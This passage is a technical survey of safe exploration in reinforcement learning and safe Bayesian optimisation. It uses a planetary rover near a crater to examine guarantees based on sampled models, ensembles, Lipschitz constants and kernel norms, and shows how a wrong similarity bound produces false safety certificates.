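Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this rule keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget. The guarantee seems to need a further condition, because the rule counts costs already incurred but not risks already taken. Suppose a fall costs 1, the budget is 0.1 and each move along the rim has a 9% risk of a fall. The prior policy drives away from the crater. The first move passes the check. If the rover survives, its cost so far is still 0, so the next move passes too, and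 so on until it falls. Even with exact knowledge of the risks, its expected discounted cost is 0.63, more than six times the budget. The rule is more convincing when each cost is small compared with the budget, such as wear on the wheels.

SOOPER learns its new policy in simulation. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would switch to the prior policy, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. The agent therefore has an incentive to avoid the fallback only if it can earn more without it. A bonus for uncertainty makes the agent explore as it learns the task, so it needs no separate exploration stage. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over $N$ episodes grows more slowly than $N$ when the information gain grows slowly enough. ActSafe's theorem bounds only the final policy's loss, so ActSafe may earn little reward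 throughout its exploration stage.

### Replacing the worst model with sampled models

Finding the exact worst case is impractical because a model is a whole function. The agent could work backwards through the steps of a drive, as on the grid, but it would have to do so for infinitely many states and, at each one, search all the next states that the band allows. A fine grid of states would again grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Treating each step separately would also be too cautious, as on the tilted ground, because it would let the worst slip at one spot change from one pass to the next. Searching over entire functions avoids this excess caution, but no general method guarantees finding the worst one.

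Vignola and colleagues draw $M$ complete functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts and require a policy to meet a slightly reduced cost budget under all of them. If one of the functions is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, a policy that meets this requirement is also safe in reality, even if the agent doesn't know which function is the close one.

The required number of functions is

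$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

The formula comes from Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. The argument has four steps:

1. A random function with mean zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere with probability $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$. This defines $\phi$.
2. The true function differs from the prior mean, but its norm is at most $B$. The chance of a draw landing within $\zeta$ of it is therefore smaller by a factor of at most $e^{B^2/2}$.
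3. With $d_x$ state variables, independent draws for all of them have to succeed together, so the exponent is multiplied by $d_x$.
4. If each draw succeeds with probability at least $p$, all $M$ fail with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

Suppose $\phi(\zeta)=5$, so that one draw in 148 stays close enough to zero. With $B=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, the agent needs about 40,000 functions for one state variable, 535 million for two and $10^{17}$ for four.

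The tolerance $\zeta$ also has to be very small. The budget reduction that covers the remaining error is $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2C_{\max}/\sigma_w$, where $C_{\max}$ is the maximum cost per step. For a 100-step drive with $C_{\max}=1$ and the noise on our track, a reduction of 1 requires $\zeta = 0.0001$ cm. A random draw is that close to zero at one position with probability about one in 125,000. At three positions far apart, the probability is about one in $2\times10^{15}$, and the theorem requires a match at every position. The experiments used only 30 functions, so the theorem doesn't explain why the policies were safe. Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer functions are enough in practice.

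As data arrive, the agent clips each function to the current band. If the band contains the true function, clipping never moves a function further from the true one, so the function that started close to it stays close. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the agent runs therefore meets the expected-cost budget.

Prajapat and colleagues use sampled functions to give a stricter guarantee. Their controller replans at every step and keeps the system within its limits at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. To do this, it surrounds each simulated path with a margin for the remaining model error and for random noise, which must have a known maximum. The margin can grow quickly. If an error can grow by 10% per step, the margin after 20 steps is 57 times the one-step error. The controller also discards functions whose predictions turn out to be too far off, but it never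 discards the close function, if there is one.

Scenario methods also test a policy on random models, but their guarantee assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the samples. Prajapat and colleagues need only the bound on the norm.

### Exploration as a constraint

The agent may learn nothing new by following a policy that is safe under all the sampled functions. An exploration bonus fixes this, but the user has to choose how heavily to weight uncertainty against reward. Vignola and colleagues instead have the agent pick the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe ones whose standard deviations along the predicted path add up to more than a threshold.

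If the policy with the highest reward already encounters enough uncertainty to reach the threshold, the constraint has no effect. If no safe policy reaches the threshold, the agent stops exploring, because its estimates of the effects of all its safe policies are accurate enough. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes. The final policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that the agent could reach by changing its starting policy gradually without ever exceeding a somewhat tighter budget. The agent cannot reach a better policy if every gradual path to it passes through unsafe policies.

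The theoretical threshold is also impractical. For a 100-step drive along our track with $\varepsilon=1$ and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the standard deviations would have to add up to less than 0.0007 cm before exploration could stop. In the experiments, Vignola and colleagues chose the threshold by hand. Exploration ended early if the threshold was too high for any safe policy to reach, and learning took longer if it was very low.

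With Gaussian processes, the algorithm stayed within the budget in every episode of all five runs on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. A version that enforced the budget only under the mean prediction exceeded it on both tasks. On the pendulum, the algorithm reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes.

The theorem doesn't cover these main runs, because they drew a new random outcome at every simulated step instead of following one function through the whole drive. In a separate comparison, the version closest to the theorem was also safe and earned similar rewards. A version that drew new functions after every episode exceeded the budget of 1.5 on the cart by an average of 0.025 in its worst trajectories.

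### Neural ensembles

Exact Gaussian-process calculations are too slow for camera images or long runs on a fast robot. For such tasks, ActSafe, SOOPER and Vignola and colleagues' algorithm all train an ensemble of a handful of neural networks to predict the next state, and use the disagreement among the networks in place of the Gaussian process's standard deviation.

The theorem behind the band no longer applies here, because nothing guarantees that the truth lies within a known multiple of the disagreement, or that one of the networks is close to the truth everywhere. Vignola and colleagues, who use five networks, say that their ensemble version is a heuristic and that the theorems don't cover it. If each network had an independent 20% chance of predicting a certain danger, all five would miss it about a third of the time. Networks trained on the same data aren't independent, so they may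 well all miss it more often than that.

An untrained ensemble also has no information about what is dangerous, so these agents need data or a safe policy before they start. In camera-based tasks, the first 200,000 of ActSafe's 5 million steps were excluded from its safety evaluation. After that, it stayed much closer to the limit on unsafe behavior than earlier methods did, though it usually earned slightly less reward than the best of them. A planetary rover would have to take those first steps in a simulator or under supervision.

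SOOPER started from prior policies trained in simulators with the wrong dynamics. In five simulated tasks, it kept the average cost within the budget throughout learning, and no other method that did so achieved a higher final reward. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm stayed within the budget in every episode of 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks. MBPO, a standard method that ignores uncertainty when judging safety, started from the same data but exceeded the budget on some tasks.

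Both groups then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres to a goal, making 60 control decisions per second. SOOPER began with a policy from a simulator. Across five runs it roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget. Vignola and colleagues began with 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving. Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, their car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the budget. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs.

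Vignola and colleagues measured safety by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and set the safety budget high enough to allow light contact with the tyres. The results are good evidence that using disagreement among networks helps to limit this kind of damage in situations similar to those in the training data, but they provide little evidence about dangers that are rare or absent there. In the one simulated task where they varied the number of networks, five were enough to meet the budget, and more networks left a larger safety margin but slightly reduced the reward.

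## Choosing the similarity measure, and what happens when it is wrong

An agent's inferences about states it has not visited depend on a bound it did not learn. Metric-E3 needs a distance, SafeMDP a Lipschitz constant, the Gaussian process methods a kernel norm, and ASE a set of analogies. If the bound is too small, the agent can approve a fatal action, and data from safe states may never reveal the error.

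### Where the bounds come from

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) names two sources for a Lipschitz constant, physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge each case. For the rover, a height map made from orbit could provide a bound on how fast the slope changes, and soil mechanics could provide a bound on how much a change in slope affects slipping. But a height map doesn't show ice, and a simulator contains only the kinds of ground its programmers included.

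A kernel norm is harder to obtain. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. An operator may know that the average slip changes by at most 5 cm per metre, but can't work out from that whether the norm is below 3 or below 30.

*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) uses data from earlier, related tasks to choose a model's settings instead of setting them by hand, an approach called meta-learning. This again assumes similarity, because the new task has to resemble the earlier ones.

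### Why samples cannot confirm a bound

The fastest change between any two samples is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the function may change faster somewhere between them. On the rover's grid the smallest distance is one square, so the rover could check the constant by sampling every square, but then it would have nothing left to infer.

Estimating a kernel norm from finite data also gives too low a value. On the previous section's track, the rover measured slips of 5 cm at $x=0$ and 8 cm at $x=2$ and assumed a norm of at most 3. If we treat the two measurements as exact, the smoothest function through them has a norm of 0.80, so a bound of 3 looks generous. But if there is ice at $x=1$ and the average slip there is 25 cm, any function through all three points has a norm of at least 10.2. The rover's band ended at 20.7 cm, so it approved a drive at $x=1$ with the crater's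 edge 25 cm away. About half of such drives would go over the edge.

Collecting more samples first does not solve the problem when some of them are dangerous. Fiedler and colleagues reject the existing estimators of Lipschitz constants because the samples those estimators need would already have to be safe.

### An ice patch on the rim

The same failure can occur on the grid under ASE. The crater is at row 5, column 5, and the square to its north, at row 4, column 5, is ice. As before, the rover assumes that every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\tau = 0.1$. It also assumes that the outcome probabilities of a move differ by at most 0.02 in L1 distance between adjacent squares. The true difference between the ice and its neighbours is 0.5, because on ice a quarter of the probability shifts from the intended direction to sliding south. Driving north from the ice square ends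 in the crater with probability 0.25.

The false certificate arises as follows:

1. The rover practises driving north at row 3, column 5, about 38,300 times. It never slides back, and its confidence width falls just below 0.03. Practice in row 4, at columns 3 and 7, gives similar results on either side of the ice.
2. The rim is one square away from row 3, so the rover adds 0.02 and gets a width just below 0.05. With the true difference it would have been 0.53, and the move would have stayed unknown.
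3. A width of 0.05 limits the chance of sliding back to 0.025. This is less than $\tau$, so the rover concludes that it cannot slide back at all.
4. The remaining outcomes all lead to squares with certified moves, so driving north from the rim joins the closed set.
5. The rim now has a certified move, so the rover may also approve moves that could end there, such as driving east from row 3, column 5.
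6. On one of these moves, the rover slips south onto the ice.

The mistake is in step 2, and every later step follows correctly from that false premise. At step 6 the rover has not yet fallen, but it has no safe move left, because every move from the ice can end in the crater. Driving north is the least dangerous. The closed set had kept the rover off the icy square until step 5.

More practice in row 3 would shrink the 0.03 but would not change the missing 0.48. $\delta$ does not cover this failure either, because it bounds the chance of misleading samples. Here the samples are accurate, and a rover that started again on the same ground would almost always issue the same certificate. The proof for CoLSafe-MDP has the same weakness. Murali and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant in the induction step from a safe state to its neighbour, so that step fails if the constant is wrong.

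If the rover gets off the ice, it learns little from having done so. Among the drives north that don't end in the crater, 73% go north and 13% go to each side, which is close to the 80%, 10% and 10% on soil. Falling into the crater is the clearest evidence that the constant is wrong.

### Value functions often jump

Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* that one smoothness assumption, that the value function is Lipschitz, often fails in problems where the agent has to reach a goal.

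One example is a swimmer in a river, whose position is a number between −1 and 1. Each stroke moves the swimmer by a chosen amount, minus the current. Reaching the right bank gives a large reward, and reaching the left bank gives a small one. The transitions change smoothly with position, but the value doesn't, because it depends on how many strokes remain. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value drops by 5% wherever the swimmer needs one more stroke. Adding a little noise to the movement turns these drops into very steep slopes.

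Gottesman and colleagues then ran an existing learning algorithm on this problem with different assumed Lipschitz constants and recorded the total reward over 50 episodes. The true constant is infinite because the value function jumps. The algorithm did best with a constant of about 1, which matches the overall slope of the value function when the jumps are ignored. Larger constants made it explore too much, and much smaller ones made it explore poorly. A false constant can therefore earn the most reward, but that doesn't make it safe to use near a crater, where the rover needs to know about the jump.

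This evidence is about values, so it counts against methods that assume values are Lipschitz, such as AdaMB, but not directly against the assumption that neighbouring squares have similar slip probabilities.

### A weaker smoothness condition

Gottesman and colleagues propose to ignore changes over distances shorter than some length $\alpha$. Their coarse-grained constant is

$$L_\alpha = \sup\left\{\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{d(x,x')} \;:\; d(x,x')\ge\alpha\right\}.$$

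For points a distance $d > \alpha$ apart, the function's values differ by at most $L_\alpha d$, as with an ordinary Lipschitz constant. For closer points, the bound is $L_\alpha(d+2\alpha)$, derived using a third point farther away. The constant $L_\alpha$ is finite for any bounded function, even one with jumps. When data are sparse, it can give much tighter bounds than the ordinary constant. Its bounds are looser close to a sample, where an uncertainty of up to $2L_\alpha\alpha$ remains however much data the agent collects.

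Unlike the ordinary constant, it can also be bounded from above using samples, provided that something limits the jumps between nearby points. Gottesman and colleagues get this limit from the agent's mobility. If the agent can get from any state to any nearby state in one step, neither state's value can be much lower than the other's. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, nearby values then differ by at most 1. Craters violate this condition because the rover can drive in but not out. The value can be close to 20 on the rim and 0 one square further south.

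The same idea applies to the rover's transitions, with $\alpha$ equal to three squares. The ice differs by 0.5 from soil three squares away, so $L_\alpha$ is at least 0.167, and the bound for adjacent squares is at least $0.167 \times 7 \approx 1.17$. The bound is valid despite the ice, but a certificate requires a width below 0.05, so the condition is too weak to approve the rim.

### What a wrong norm does in experiments

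The best measurements of the effects of a wrong bound come from safe Bayesian optimisation. There, an algorithm searches for the best settings of a machine, such as a controller, by trying them one at a time, and it must never try settings whose performance falls below a threshold. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for this, certifies new settings much as SafeMDP certifies squares, although it has no states to travel between.

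Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a kernel norm of 10. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. They always gave SafeOpt a correct Lipschitz constant but varied the assumed norm. The theoretical bands had a permitted failure probability of 1%. In one version, they replaced these bands with the common rule of thumb of two standard deviations.

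| Setting | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

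The guarantee has to hold for each function. With a norm of 2.5, the algorithm failed on one function more than thirteen times as often as permitted, even though the average violation rate was below the permitted 1%.

The rule of thumb, a band of two standard deviations, did worse. In a test by Fiedler and colleagues, the true function left such a band somewhere in 27% of datasets on average, and the rate varied enormously between functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the same band for their pendulum, which never fell, but one success is weak evidence that the band will work for another system.

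LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, drops the norm from the safety check. If a measurement $y$ at $x$ has an error of at most $E$, the algorithm certifies $x'$ when

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose what to try next, so a bad kernel or norm can waste trials but can't make one unsafe. If $L$ and $E$ are right, the safety guarantee holds with certainty, not just with probability $1-\delta$. In the experiment, though, LoSBO always received a Lipschitz constant 10% above the value computed on a fine grid, so its perfect safety record shows the benefit of not relying on the norm but doesn't test the effect of a wrong constant. LoSBO also has no guarantee of exploring well.

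The rover could use this rule for slopes, which it can measure to within a few degrees, but not directly for slip probabilities. On any one drive the rover either slips or doesn't, so if the slip probability is 0.1, an estimate from that drive can be off by 0.9.

### What caution costs

The table also shows why one can't simply assume a very large norm. Doubling the correct value more than doubled the share of runs that never got started. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows what a "very conservative" norm would be in a given problem. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) reduces conservatism in a different way, by deriving a new error bound for Gaussian noise. A tighter band lets an algorithm certify more with the same data.

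A cautious Lipschitz constant has the same drawback. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* says this drawback seems unavoidable for any numerical assumption made in advance. In the slope example, with a constant of 4 degrees per square, a slope of at most 21 degrees was enough to certify a neighbouring square. Doubling the constant to 8 lowers that limit to 17 degrees. Raising it to 14 lowers the limit to 11 degrees, so the rover can't leave its safe seed, where the ground slopes at about 12 degrees.

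ASE leaves even less room to raise the assumed difference per square. With $\tau = 0.1$, it accepts only analogues that differ by less than 0.025, so going from 0.02 to 0.03 rules out every neighbour. The direct test for possible outcomes would tolerate a larger difference, but far less than the 0.5 needed to allow for the ice.

### Estimating the bound while learning

An agent can re-estimate the norm as data arrive instead of fixing it in advance. The algorithm in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) does this after every trial. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and takes roughly the 92nd percentile of their norms. A neural network's estimate can raise this value further. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low twice. That is well within the guarantee, but with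 the paper's settings the guarantee allows the estimate to be too low with probability 0.1, which is high for a rover that cannot recover from a fall.

In another test, on a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt failed to find the optimum when it assumed a norm of 25 and made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1. The new algorithm found the optimum safely. Functions tend to change fastest in unsafe areas, so using one norm for the whole domain would make the agent too cautious elsewhere. The algorithm therefore also estimates separate norms for small regions around the data.

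Instead of relying on a guessed norm, the proof assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions come from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption imposes a prior on the unknown function. If the random functions contain nothing like an ice patch, their norms provide no protection against one.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, need no such distribution. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, compute the norm of the smoothest function through each set of points, and extrapolate the rising sequence of norms to its limit. For sufficiently smooth functions and certain kernels, theory gives the form of the curve to fit. One version of the method estimates the norm, and another is meant to give an upper bound. Wenzel and colleagues report that the second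 version always gave an upper bound where they knew the true norm, but one of their results is too low, at 4.49873 against a true value of 4.49880. The shortfall is negligible, but the method extrapolates from finitely many points, and they describe it as partly heuristic.

If the function doesn't belong to the kernel's space, for example because it has a jump, the norms keep growing as the grid gets finer. This growth is a useful warning sign only if the samples get ever closer to the jump. The method also requires exact measurements that are safe to take anywhere, with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. That suits a function someone can compute, such as an existing controller, but not unexplored terrain.

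Other methods model the jumps explicitly. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies a random generator of functions, which may include discontinuous ones. The algorithm adjusts each sampled function to fit the data and uses the highest and lowest values at each point as its uncertainty band. Tokmak and colleagues used this method to tune a controller on a real pendulum without a safety violation.

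For the rover, each function could be a map of the chance of sliding back on a drive north. With 100 squares, their formula requires roughly 4,700 sampled maps for the band to contain the true map with probability 0.95, at 99% confidence. Suppose the generator puts ice on each square with probability 0.01. Then every unvisited square will almost certainly be icy on at least one map, so the rover can't approve any of them. If the probability is one in 100,000 instead, there is a 95% chance that no map has ice on the rim, in which case the rover approves it. The decision therefore depends on how common the user believes ice is, and the guarantee holds only if the true map comes from the same distribution as the samples.

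### Learning which states are alike

An agent can also try to learn the similarity measure itself. The classic definition is the bisimulation metric, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced for Markov decision processes in 2004. It treats two states as close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states:

$$d(s,\tilde s)=\max_a\Big[\,|R(s,a)-R(\tilde s,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T(\cdot\mid\tilde s,a)\big)\Big].$$

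Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, with $d$ as the distance between next states. The metric is defined in terms of itself, and one can compute it by starting from zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The optimal values of two states differ by at most $d$, so the metric avoids the problem that geometric distance has with value functions.

This metric is less suited to local inference, for two reasons. First, two soil squares with the same slip probabilities can be far apart under it if only one is next to a crater. ASE can still share data between them, because it matches outcomes rather than destinations. Second, and more seriously, the formula contains the transition probabilities of both states, which the rover lacks at the rim. A neural network could learn to predict the distance from camera images, but it would have to extrapolate to the unvisited square, and it would predict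 a distance near zero between soil and ice that looks like soil.

A learned similarity measure is easier to justify when the agent can sample both of the things being compared. In *Towards safe multi-task Bayesian optimization*, Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2024) combine a real system with a simplified model that is easier to evaluate, and learn how similar the two are during the optimisation. Even if the two agree on the settings tried so far, they may not agree on the next one.

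### Testing the assumption during operation

The rover can test its constant wherever it has data. The simplest test is to watch for an outcome that a certificate ruled out, such as sliding back on a drive north. A single slide refutes the certificate. If there is ice on harmless ground, the rover slides back on a quarter of its drives north, so it has a 0.94 probability of sliding at least once in ten drives and revealing the ice.

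The rover then has to withdraw every certificate that depended on the constant, possibly including the one for the square it is on. If it recalibrates to 0.5 per square, it can no longer infer anything about a neighbour. It can rely only on pairs it has tried itself, and it needs a way to reach them that doesn't use the withdrawn certificates.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the rover thoroughly checks 60 randomly chosen squares and finds no ice. We can then be 95% confident that less than 5% of the squares in the area it sampled from are icy. But this bound may not hold at the rim, which isn't typical of that area. If craters are shaded and collect ice, the squares the rover can't test are also the most likely to differ from those it tested.

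### Trying every pair instead

A rover that assumes no similarity and counts outcomes separately for each state-action pair can't make this mistake. No amount of practice in row 3 gets it a certificate for the ice. But counting assumes the ground stays the same between visits, and a certificate still requires a minimum transition probability.

The data for the direct test is hard to collect, because the test needs 153 tries at driving north from the rim and the rover's chance of surviving even ten is under 6%. Falls in a simulator would do no damage, but the rover would then depend on how closely the simulator matches the real ground.

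On open ground, the rover can try each pair 153 times, so it can rely on counts there and use inference only for the moves it can't safely try. Fewer certificates then depend on the similarity measure, but those for moves beside the craters still do, and they are no safer than before.
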